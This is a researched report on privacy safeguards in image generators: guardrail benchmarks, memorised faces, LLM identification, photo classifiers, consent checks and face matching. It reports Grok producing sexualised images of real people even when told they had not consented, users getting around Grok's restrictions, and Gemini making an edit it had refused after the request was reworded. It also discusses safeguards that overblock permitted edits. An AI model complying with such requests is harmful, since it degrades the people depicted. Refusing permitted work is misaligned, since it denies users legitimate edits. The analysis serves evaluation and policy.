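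The largest test so far comes from Sony AI. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) covers 201 celebrities, fictional characters and commercial logos, roughly balanced between Eastern and Western countries and between more and less mainstream names. It uses nine prompts for each, 1,809 in total, of which 414 concern 46 celebrities.

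Three of the nine prompts give the name, either with only a label, such as the person's occupation, or followed by a description of up to 60 words. Of the six that omit the name, two are descriptions of about 30 words, two are descriptions of about 60 words, and two are lists of up to 50 keywords. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the descriptions and keywords under instructions to cover appearance and avoid names and aliases, and a filter discarded any attempt that contained a name.

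In March 2026, the researchers ran every prompt through fourteen image models, three with downloadable weights and eleven that companies offered as online services. They generated two images per prompt unless the service refused. They then used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether each picture contained anything recognisable.

Outside the logo category, Amazon's Titan Image G2 and Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly every prompt that contained a name, including celebrities' names. Stability AI's services refused only about 1% of all prompts, and the three downloadable models refused none.

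Without the name, most models let celebrity prompts through, but few of the pictures contained a recognisable likeness. These are the rates for five of the models and the average for all fourteen, with each cell giving the 30-word descriptions, the 60-word descriptions and the keyword lists in that order:

| Model | Refused | Recognisable likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 18%, 39%, 23% | 4%, 5%, 4% |
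| Nano Banana (Google) | 39%, 34%, 4% | 12%, 8%, 16% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 5%, 7%, 2% | 10%, 15%, 16% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 1%, 0%, 0% | 20%, 20%, 11% |
| Flux.1-dev (downloadable) | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 4%, 1% |
| Average of all 14 | 6%, 6%, 4% | 8%, 8%, 7% |

Titan and Nano Banana account for most of the refusals of full descriptions. Nano Banana's figures are less reliable than the rest, because its interface had no error code for blocked content and the researchers counted its "unknown" errors instead. Flux refused nothing but also drew almost no recognisable celebrities, so a low likeness rate doesn't show that a filter is working.

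Celebrities were harder to elicit than the other categories. Across all five categories, prompts without a name produced something recognisable 27% to 28% of the time, compared with about 50% for prompts with a name. Unnamed superheroes appeared in nearly half of attempts, probably because a costume is much easier to describe than a face.

Hoag and colleagues also compared results by region and fame, with all categories combined. Eastern and Western subjects had similar rates of refusal and recognition. The services refused prompts about more mainstream subjects only 1.2 times as often as prompts about less mainstream ones, but the pictures were recognisable 1.7 times as often. Filters that relied mainly on lists of famous names would probably produce a bigger gap in refusals. But Llama 3.1 8B had chosen the less mainstream subjects, so truly obscure people were probably missing.

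### How far to trust the 8%

The judge in the Sony AI test was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the best of fourteen candidates on a set of 14,809 labelled images. Its accuracy was 67.7%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 71.3%. These figures imply a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 61%. A judge that answered "yes" for every image would have had an F1 score of about 63%, because 46% of the images were positive.

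Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may come from the labels. The labellers recorded whether an image showed the intended subject, while the judge had to say whether it showed any celebrity, character or logo. The same mismatch affects the main results, because a picture that looked like a different celebrity would count as a hit. When only 8% of the pictures count as recognisable, a false-positive rate of a few per cent could account for a large share of them. The judge is also likely to recognise famous faces better than obscure ones, so Hoag and colleagues warn that the measured gap between more and less famous people may be too large.

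They give several other reasons for caution:

- The descriptions of some celebrities were fairly generic, which could explain the low likeness rate. Developers may also have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the output.
- Language models wrote most of the prompts, and a filter that itself relies on a language model may catch such prompts more easily than ones that people write.
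- The error codes showed that a service had blocked something, but not whether it had matched a name, judged the prompt risky or rejected the finished image.
- The services may have changed since March.

In their 2024 test on celebrities, Yang and colleagues used career facts and often got the intended person, whereas the list of looks in the other test seldom produced anyone recognisable. The two tests used different models and judges, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is what we would expect from counting the bits of identifying information in each kind of description.

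### An innocent prompt reproduces a real person

In *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, first released in 2025, Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026) found that an image model could generate a real person's face even when the prompt described no one and asked only for a plain item of clothing that the person had once modelled.

The cause seems to be how online shops make their pictures. A print-on-demand shop photographs a person in a blank T-shirt once, and its software pastes thousands of designs onto that photo. A dataset scraped from the web can therefore contain a huge number of images that differ only in the design. An image model trained on them may learn the whole photo, including the person, as a template and connect it to the product's name. Software that removes duplicates from training data can miss these images because no two are exactly alike.

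Yarkoni and colleagues worked mostly with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. They collected 108 product phrases from archived shop pages and combined each with simple colours and patterns, producing about 11,400 images. To find repeats, they masked out the part of each image that showed the design and compared the rest, then searched the web and the shops' own pages for the original photos. Of the 108 phrases, 43 led to at least one reproduced template, for 67 templates in total.

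Most of these were harmless pictures of things like rugs, phone cases and shower curtains. The pictures of real people came from short requests for ordinary T-shirts and T-shirt dresses. The researchers traced several of these people to product photos on Redbubble and Zazzle, including one whom a magazine had already named. Earlier studies had also extracted real faces from image models, but usually with prompts that named the person.

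Whether a picture copies part of another is partly a matter of opinion, so the researchers showed 70 volunteers a source photo beside two images generated from the same prompt and asked which contained copied elements. The volunteers' answers supported the researchers' labels. The researchers also found images that blended elements of different photos, such as a tattoo from one on a figure with hair from another. Friends may recognise someone by a tattoo even if the face is wrong.

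The product phrases appeared in 12,706 of 7.13 million recorded user prompts for Midjourney and 818 of 1.8 million for Stable Diffusion. The researchers reran 35 short ones, and 15 reproduced a template. The sample was small and hand-picked, and a template needn't contain a person, so the result is weak evidence of how often users get a stranger's face. Newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, still reproduced some templates, but less often.

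An input check would find no reference to a person in a request for a T-shirt. An output check would rarely have the clothing model's face on file, because the people in these photos aren't famous. The generator has learned their faces anyway, and associates them with a product instead of a name. Yarkoni and colleagues also tried an existing detector of memorised images. It caught 72% of the template images, but only 52% of its flags were correct. A related method for preventing memorised output reduced the number of phrases that produced a template from 28 to 22. Cleaning up the training data looks more promising than anything a service could do while handling a request.

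### Asking a language model who it is

When the evidence is the description, a safety monitor can ask a language model whether the description fits one real person, who that is, and how sure the model is. The monitor can then remove one detail at a time and ask again, using a new conversation each time so that earlier answers don't influence the next.

Suppose a prompt describes a physicist, born in Warsaw, who won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. Any capable model will identify her as Marie Curie. If the monitor removes the birthplace, the answer should stay the same, because nobody else has won in two sciences. If it removes the prizes, the description fits many physicists, and the model's answer should reflect that. The prizes therefore identify her, and a system designed to make the request anonymous would have to start by removing them. If the name changes with every deletion, the model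 was probably guessing.

Deleting one detail is often not enough to hide a celebrity's identity. In *Man vs the machine*, Patsakis and Lykousas (2023) gave GPT-3.5 1,080 descriptions of 20 people famous in Britain, with names and other identifying details already masked. It named the right person for 784 of them (72.6%), compared with 26.4% for human volunteers. The researchers then took the original texts of those 784, had the model list every word that could identify the person, and deleted those words. The model still identified the person in 58.5% of them. So if a monitor removes one clue and still gets the same name, the remaining clues are probably strong too.

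Changing details has a similar weakness. Wen and Li replaced some true details in anonymised interviews with plausible false ones, and the models' average success rate at identifying the person fell from 75% to 34%. But several reasoning models detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still identified the right person.

A model's stated confidence is useful if someone has tested it for that particular model. The interviews in *AgentDoxx* were synthetic, but each drew on a real person's public web pages, so the correct answer was known. The six strongest set-ups with web search were right about 18% to 45% of all the names they proposed, but 89% to 97% of those they marked as high or very high confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much less consistent, as its "very high" answers were right 97% of the time and its "high" answers only 44%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident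 without web search, and the share of its "very high" answers that were correct fell from 99% to 55%.

### People whom only their own circle would recognise

This kind of check works for celebrities because the model's training data includes information about them. It also works fairly well for less famous people if there is enough about them on the web. In Wen and Li's test, three models identified 15% to 28% of the 822 interview subjects without web search, and the five best set-ups with web search identified 47% to 48%.

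But those subjects had all introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. When Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in 1,250 real, anonymised interviews about work, they found matches for only 43, or 3.4%, and could not confirm them. Scientists, who publish, were easier to find in the same collection. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an agent that receives a profile without names and searches the web for a match. Wen and Li report that this approach identified 9 of 33 scientists. Similarly, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) found earlier, in *Anonymity at Risk?*, that language models often recognised people from anonymised Wikipedia articles but struggled to identify the parties in Swiss court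 decisions.

Searching the web for every request would be a poor remedy. The five best set-ups averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview, which is a long wait for a picture. Searching can also lead the model to identify the wrong person. When the right name was in the search results but the model chose someone else, it named a specific, uninvolved person in 82% of cases.

A monitor could instead estimate how many people fit a description, without trying to name anyone. Zheng and colleagues built a method called BRANCH to do this. A language model picks out the personal details in a text, puts them in a convenient order, works out which depend on which, and separately estimates the share of people who match each one. A program then multiplies the results. On Reddit posts and chatbot conversations, the best version's estimate was within a factor of five of the human annotators' figure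 73% of the time. When the same model reasoned through the whole problem in a single pass, the rate was 59%, and in one case it estimated that 2.5 million people fitted a description that matched exactly one person.

Repeating the estimate indicates how reliable it is. When another model ran BRANCH five times on each post, the average estimate was within the factor of five for 86% of the posts where the runs roughly agreed and 49% of those where they didn't.

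Counting would at least flag the pharmacist, whether or not the model knows her. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Siyan, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) apply a version of BRANCH that needs less computation to chatbot messages, because people can reveal who they are without mentioning a name or address. They caution that nobody has calibrated their estimates against real population statistics, and that BRANCH often underestimates k because it treats related details as independent. Underestimating k is a safe mistake for someone protecting their own privacy, but it would lead to more false positives in an image service.

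Fiction is a bigger problem for this approach. A novelist might give an invented detective an age, a job, a home town and an unusual past, and the expected number of people who fit could be 0.01. A precise description of a real person would give roughly the same number. So even when the estimate shows that a description is specific enough to single someone out, it can't establish whether that person exists.

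Some details have no statistics behind them. A user might describe a colleague by a nickname, a way of laughing and what happened at last year's office party. Everyone in the office would know who it was, but a language model would have no basis for estimating how many people fit the description. Zheng and colleagues note that a k of 1 in their own scores means that somebody who already knows the person and the circumstances could identify them, and such a reader may well be a friend. In the office example, only the user and the people the user might send the picture to could check whether the description identifies the colleague.

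## Photographs supplied by the user

If a user uploads a photo of someone instead of describing them, the service's task becomes easier in one respect. It only has to determine whether the image shows a real person, not which person the user means. It can then protect a senator, a neighbour and a colleague with the same rules, without identifying them.

OpenAI moved towards this approach in March 2025, when it gave ChatGPT an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the generator could draw many public figures from their names alone. OpenAI had tried to block such images in DALL·E, but it chose to allow them for adult public figures in the new generator. It applied the safeguards it used for edits to uploaded photos of people, which aim to block erotic and hateful imagery, among other things. Public figures could also opt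 out, and only the opt-out requires the system to identify the person depicted.

### From the upload to the edit

Suppose a user uploads a neighbour's photo and types "put him in handcuffs". A thorough service would first check whether the image contains a person, then judge whether that person looks photographed or drawn and whether they might be under 18. When OpenAI launched the GPT-4o image generator, it did not allow any edits to photorealistic pictures of children. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes tighter limits on anything the video model made from an upload that seemed to show a minor.

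Some services also check for well-known faces. Scenario, a platform that offers other companies' image and video models, checks reference photos sent to two video models from the Chinese company ByteDance. If it finds a match, the job fails with the message "Detected likeness to public figure(s)", and Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright* advises customers to use an AI-generated portrait instead. The neighbour's photo would pass this check because he isn't well known.

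The last step before generation is to judge the photo and the prompt together. A photo of a neighbour and a request to draw a man in handcuffs are each harmless alone, but combining them could make it look as if the neighbour had been arrested. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists a combined analysis of this kind alongside separate checks on the prompt, the uploaded image and the finished picture.

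### How well a classifier finds real-looking people

For the GPT-4o generator, OpenAI built a classifier that labels each upload as "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult", or "photorealistic child". If a picture shows both an adult and a child, the label should be "child".

OpenAI tested it on close to 4,000 images of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not. The last two columns of this table are calculated from OpenAI's figures:

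| What the classifier had to find | Images | Precision | Recall | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any photorealistic person | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 | 20 | 211 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 | 206 | 178 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 33 | 270 |

The estimate of 211 assumes that 2,033 images truly show a photorealistic person and that OpenAI calculated precision and recall on the same test set. The classifier found 99% of those images, or about 2,013. They make up 90.5% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 2,224 images in total, including 211 that did not show a photorealistic person. Rounding in the published figures could put this number anywhere between 209 and 214. Slightly under 2,000 images in the test set did not show such a person, so the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of them.

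The classifier therefore rarely misses a real-looking person, but it is much worse at telling adults from children. It failed to label 206 adults as adults. It gave only about 20 people of any age the label "no photorealistic person", so it must have labelled at least about 186 of these adults, a fifth of all the adults, as children. OpenAI tuned the classifier to err in this direction, and the launch rules would have prevented each of these adults from editing their own photo.

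In ordinary use, an even larger share of the "child" labels might be wrong, because more than half of the photorealistic people in the test were children. Suppose 1,000 photos of people include 100 children. If the classifier performed as it did in the test, it would correctly label 97 of the children but also label about 180 adults as children, so only about 35% of its "child" labels would be right. The true figure could be higher if OpenAI deliberately chose young-looking adults for the test. The 11% may also overstate the problem, because the test images without a photorealistic person seem to have been drawings and other pictures of people, which are harder to rule out than photos without people.

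These figures are 20 months old. OpenAI has since retrained its safety models, but its September 2026 system card gives results for the whole system and none for this classifier.

### Portraits of nobody, game characters, paintings and groups

An image's appearance determines whether it is photorealistic, but not whether its subject is real, which depends on where the image came from. Holiday photos are usually photorealistic and show real subjects, but an image can have one of these properties without the other.

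The novelist from the earlier example might generate a portrait of the detective with one service and upload it to another to add a raincoat. The classifier should label the portrait "photorealistic adult". If the service takes this to mean "real adult", it has made a false positive. Something similar happened when a Guardian reporter asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated image of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini at first declined on the grounds that it could not alter a real person's appearance without their consent. It made the edit after the reporter reworded the request, so the refusal did not reliably protect anyone.

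SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, removed a woman's hijab straight away but declined to remove a dress. ChatGPT explained that removing the dress would expose the body. The answers seem to have depended on the garment, and they reveal little about whether either system took the woman for a real person. A rule that only prevents exposure of the body would miss much of the harm to a real woman who wears a hijab.

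A screenshot from a modern video game raises the same problem, but some game characters are invented, while others have faces that the studio scanned from actors. A photorealism check would treat both as real people, which is wrong for the invented characters and roughly right for the scanned ones.

Paintings can cause the opposite error. An oil portrait of the neighbour may be an excellent likeness, but it should get the label "no photorealistic person". A service that protects only photorealistic people would then apply its ordinary rules. If the user asks the service to turn the painting into a photo, a photorealistic person appears only in the output, and the service would have to run its check again on the finished picture to detect this.

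In a group photo, the strictest label given to any one person applies to everyone. Under OpenAI's launch rules, an adult could not have changed the colour of the sky in their own beach photo if a child was in the background. A more precise system would work out which people the edit affects, but consent would still be a problem, because a user who is one of six friends in a picture can consent only for themselves.

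### Telling a generated face from a photograph

To help the novelist, a service could try to detect AI-generated faces and exempt them from its rules on real people. OpenAI's test of its classifier had no separate category for such faces, so it doesn't show how well this would work. Detectors tend to do worse on resized or compressed pictures and on pictures from generators they were not trained on, so a low error rate in one test may not carry over to other pictures.

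Exempting AI-generated portraits would be risky even with a good detector. Suppose users upload 10,000 portraits, of which 2,000 are AI-generated, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds (these numbers are invented). It would exempt 1,900 generated portraits and 400 photos of real people, so about one in six exempted pictures would show someone the rules were meant to protect. Wrongly exempting a real person is also the worse error, because it could put the neighbour in a degrading picture, while mistaking the detective for a real person would only take up some of the novelist's time.

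Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images could not establish whether an uploaded picture shows a real person, because a generated picture can depict one. A user could make a synthetic picture of a neighbour with one service and upload it to another. The detector would correctly classify the picture as generated, and if the second service treated that as proof that the person was fictional, the neighbour would lose the protection it gives real people.

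Provenance data, the information attached to a file about its origin, has the same limitation. ChatGPT Images 2.5 adds a signed record to its pictures in an industry format called C2PA, along with SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. If the detective's portrait carries either, a service can be fairly confident that an AI tool produced the file. But the tool would put the same watermark on an edited photo of the neighbour. A complete C2PA record can distinguish the two cases by listing the source images, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record.

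Missing provenance data proves very little about whether a photo is authentic, because many generators add none and most ordinary photos have none. A signed record from a camera is better evidence of authenticity, though someone could have photographed a screen. OpenAI acknowledges that there is no single solution to provenance.

A company has better evidence about pictures its own models generated. OpenAI kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, and a similar tool could find the request behind an uploaded portrait and check whether it included a reference photo. This would require the company to keep records of users' requests, and it would not work for pictures from other generators. Without such evidence, the safer default is to treat a photorealistic person as real, although this will frustrate some novelists who upload portraits of invented characters.

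### What consent checks prove

A service that treats everyone in a photo as real can still allow some edits. Most people who upload a photo of themselves or a friend want something harmless, and the person shown may have agreed to the edit, but the service has to find out whether they have.

When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, OpenAI restricted uploads of photos showing photorealistic people. It also set out to block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. A person captured their own appearance and voice, decided who could use them, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also view and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also describes stricter limits that the person could turn on, for example on embarrassing situations and major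 changes to their appearance.

Videos with a person's likeness also had their own safeguards. In OpenAI's tests on sexual content, the output checks blocked 98.4% of unsafe videos that used a likeness and 96.0% of those that did not. They passed 97.6% of acceptable videos with a likeness and 96.2% of those without. The two sets of prompts were different, so the gap may not be due to the safeguards alone.

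In March 2026, OpenAI began letting Sora users make videos from photos of family and friends. Users first had to attest that they had the right to upload the photo and that the people shown had consented. OpenAI applied even stricter limits to these videos than to those made with characters, which suggests that it trusted the attestation less. The Sora product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

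An attestation proves only that the user made a statement. It contains no information from the person in the photo, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no check on whether the statement is true. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 users each upload a photo of someone, 50 of them without that person's consent, and the attestation requirement deters 10 of those 50. The other 40 attest falsely and the 950 with consent attest truthfully, so the share of photos without consent falls only from 5% to about 4%. A user who intends to humiliate someone has little reason to be honest. The attestation may still be useful later, because a user who made a false statement can't easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

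A captured likeness is much stronger evidence, because the person has to take part. It still doesn't prove that they would agree to a particular scene, so the controls over drafts and the right to delete are important. Withdrawing permission can't recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. If a person has never signed up, the system can only refuse to depict them. For photos of these people, a service must either believe the user or limit what anyone can do with a photo of a person.

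### Grok and the photos on X

Grok had no consent check and no effective limits when users began using it to undress people in photos at the end of 2025. The fullest account of how this happened is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which draws on statements from xAI and X Corp., the company that runs the social network X.

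From about April 2025, users could ask Grok's account on X to edit a picture, and the result appeared publicly in the same thread. In July, xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model that better preserved the face in the original photo. On 23 and 24 December, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including those that other people had posted. X therefore knew that many of the photos came from someone else's account, which was at least a hint that the person shown had not agreed to the edit.

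Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, and AI Forensics, the research group that published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), made their own estimates.

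| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December – 8 January | 65% were sexualised, including 101 images of children |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 25 December – 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |

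The first two results, applied to all the images, give about 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images. The higher figure includes men and children and counts anyone in swimwear or underwear. The Center also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. That estimate is based on 101 images, so sampling error could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly.

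None of these figures is a count of real people depicted without their consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not examine the original photos or the prompts, so its total could include invented people and users who edited pictures of themselves. In a smaller study of the requests, a PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected about 500 posts. According to The Guardian, nearly three-quarters of them asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. That share can't simply be applied to the 3 million finished images, because it comes from a small set of requests, but with a share that high, it is hard to believe that most of the images were harmless.

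The people in the pictures included well-known musicians and actresses as well as ordinary users of X. A blocklist of famous names or faces would not have protected the ordinary users, but a rule against sexualising any real-looking person in an uploaded photo would have covered both groups.

### What xAI changed, and what testers found afterwards

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on the same day it blocked the account from producing sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and extended the block to the other versions of Grok on 14 January. X announced that nobody could use the account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

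By 13 and 14 January, close to 10% of the images that AI Forensics sampled from the account's public output showed people in minimal attire, down from more than half. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not extend to the private versions, Grok's app and website, which contradicts what xAI told the commissioner.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the first batch, between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person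 was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person.

In a second batch, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the batches. If the two batches were otherwise comparable, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten, so the improvement may not be real. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests.

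These results are better evidence of Grok's rules than of its ability to recognise a real person. The reporters stated outright that there was no consent, which removed the uncertainty an attestation is supposed to address, and Grok usually made the picture anyway. When it didn't, it sometimes returned a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person. That protects the person in the photo, but the user may not realise that Grok has declined the request.

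X told the commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner was unimpressed because X had not given the total number of violations, and xAI had supplied no figures for the separate app and website. The companies also argued that users were responsible for what they made and therefore for obtaining consent. The commissioner disagreed because the companies had built the tool and ran it commercially. He accepted that verifying the consent of everyone depicted might be impractical on a service like this, but concluded that in that case the companies should have prevented sexualised deepfakes by technical means. On this reasoning, an unverified consent box would probably not have been enough.

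The commissioner recommended in June that the companies suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies declined, but agreed to independent annual audits and quarterly reports with statistics. By then xAI had added measures to recognise requests to alter clothing and detect minors in photos, but the commissioner found that it had not yet shown that they worked.

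That same week, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women made with Grok. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), some were stylised and others looked photorealistic, and users had found ways around the restrictions. Some of the material disappeared after WIRED asked about it. The review shows that the safeguards still failed at times, but not how often, because nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok refused.

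The European Commission opened its own investigation in January and had not announced a decision by 3 December. That day, Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the case would test whether Europe can enforce its existing rules. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three published reports had mentioned Grok.

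## Comparing generated faces with real faces

When a picture is generated from text, the output check must determine whether the face belongs to a particular real person, usually by comparing it with stored faces of known people. Realism is not enough to decide this, because a good portrait of a fictional detective looks as real as a portrait of a real senator. A rule protecting every photorealistic face would stop the generator from drawing realistic people at all. A service can apply such a rule to photos that users upload.

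### From a picture to a match

The software first finds each face in the picture and aligns it so that the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place. A neural network converts the aligned face into an embedding, typically a list of several hundred numbers. The software then compares this embedding with those of known faces in a stored collection called the gallery.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

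cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a simplified example with three numbers per face, a generated portrait has the embedding (2, 3, 6), and the gallery contains Senator Marsh at (1, 2, 2) and an actor at (6, −2, 3). The lengths of these embeddings are 7, 3 and 7. The portrait's similarity to the senator is (2 + 6 + 12) / 21, or about 0.95, and its similarity to the actor is (12 − 6 + 18) / 49, or about 0.49. The system reports a match with only the senator if the threshold is 0.6, but with both people if it is 0.4.

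No threshold suits every system, because each algorithm has its own scale. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, gives the example of two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 scored the pair 0.562, which was too low for a match. Another from 2025 scored it only 0.412, which was a strong match on that algorithm's scale. A score of 0.95 also does not mean there is a 95% chance that two photos show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities.

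Operators instead choose a threshold by its false match rate. They measure this rate by comparing many pairs of photos of different people and calculating the share of pairs that reach the threshold. According to Grother, Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for Face ID, the face lock on its phones.

### Why a bigger gallery produces more false matches

One in a million sounds safe, and it is when a phone compares its user with one stored face. An output check may compare each generated face with thousands. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula. If the false match rate is f and the gallery contains N people, the chance that a stranger's face matches at least one of them is

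1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

With f at one in a million, the chance grows like this:

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match per face |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

A gallery of 10,000 people would cover many public figures. If a check against it wrongly flagged 1% of portraits of invented people, a service that generates a million such portraits a day would get about 10,000 false matches. If another 1,000 portraits a day showed someone in the gallery, and the check caught them all, only about 9% of the flagged portraits would be correct matches.

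To keep the error at 1% with a million people on file, the false match rate would have to fall to one in 100 million. That takes a stricter threshold, which misses more true matches.

The formula applies to algorithms that search by comparing the new face with every stored face separately. NIST found that most algorithms work this way, but a significant minority don't. Some of those adjust their scores to keep the frequency of false matches about the same for any gallery size. An operator would have to test such an algorithm on a gallery of realistic size.

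### Accuracy today, and for whom

Recent algorithms are very good at finding a person who is in the gallery. Grother put his own 2004 portrait in a gallery with portraits of 12 million other people, then searched for it with photos taken between 2003 and 2021. Ten algorithms ranked the right portrait first with a high score, even for a photo in full profile, though searches with a few harder photos failed. This demonstration tested one man with real photos. A generated image of a senator only approximates the senator's face, so it may score lower than a real photo would.

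False matches are much more common in some groups than in others. In one of Grother's examples, a single algorithm compared pairs of men aged 20 to 35 at a threshold that gave one false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall. The rate was about 1 in 24,000 for pairs of men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for pairs born in Ghana. By the gallery formula, a man born in Poland would have about a 4% chance of falsely matching someone in a gallery of 1,000 other Polish-born men. For a man born in Ghana and a gallery of 1,000 other Ghanaian-born men, the chance would be about 48%.

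In another example from NIST, one algorithm searching a gallery of about 350,000 people had a false positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. Part of the gap comes from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If false matches mostly occur within a group and rise in proportion to its size, the gallery accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60. These are single examples, and other algorithms have smaller gaps.

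NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches come mainly from real anatomical similarity and occur even in pristine photos, and that false match rates can differ between groups when an algorithm's training data includes too few people from one of them. Operators normally use one threshold for everybody, so an image service with such an algorithm would mistake invented East Asian women for celebrities and block them far more often than invented Eastern European women, even if its written policy treated both groups identically.

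Blur also adds errors. Grother found that comparing very small faces, such as one of 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for different people, and that turning the head away from the camera increases both false matches and misses. Faces in the background of a generated crowd are often small and turned away, so a service would do better to ignore the smallest ones than to trust a match.

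### Twins and lookalikes

Twins are the extreme case of two people with similar faces. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. They set each threshold to give one false match in 10,000 comparisons between people of the same sex in an ordinary collection of police photos. These are the results for five of the most accurate algorithms:

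| Who is in the two photos | Falsely matched |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | Over 99% |

Most of the twins whose type was known were identical, so the figures for fraternal twins come from a small sample. A threshold high enough to tell twins apart would also have rejected so many genuine matches that the algorithms would have been useless. The algorithms that did best on ordinary photos were no better than the others with twins, and Grother still listed twins as a limitation in 2026.

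Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that fine skin texture could tell twins apart in high-resolution photos. Skin texture is unlikely to help with generated faces, because an image model can make up pores and moles.

If Senator Marsh had an identical twin, the check would match a picture of either sister to the senator. That match would be wrong for a real photo of the twin. But if the face was generated from a vague description, there may be no correct answer about which sister it shows unless the prompt or caption identifies her. Either sister could have reason to object to a degrading picture.

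Unrelated lookalikes are harder to study than twins because nobody keeps a register of them. NIST has a separate test for twins but none for lookalikes. The gallery formula gives a rough estimate of how many people the software would count as lookalikes. At one false match per million comparisons, an invented face would on average match about eight thousand of the world's eight billion people, and probably more if it belonged to a group with a high false match rate, so the novelist's detective almost certainly looks like a real person. A match is stronger evidence that the prompt targets a particular person if the prompt also names them or mentions their job.

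### Asking a model to name the face

Instead of a gallery, a service can use a celebrity classifier trained to recognise a fixed list of people, or show the picture to a vision-language model and ask who it shows.

| Method | Whom it can recognise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Anyone with a photo in the gallery | More false matches as the gallery grows |
| Celebrity classifier | People on its training list | Needs retraining to add someone |
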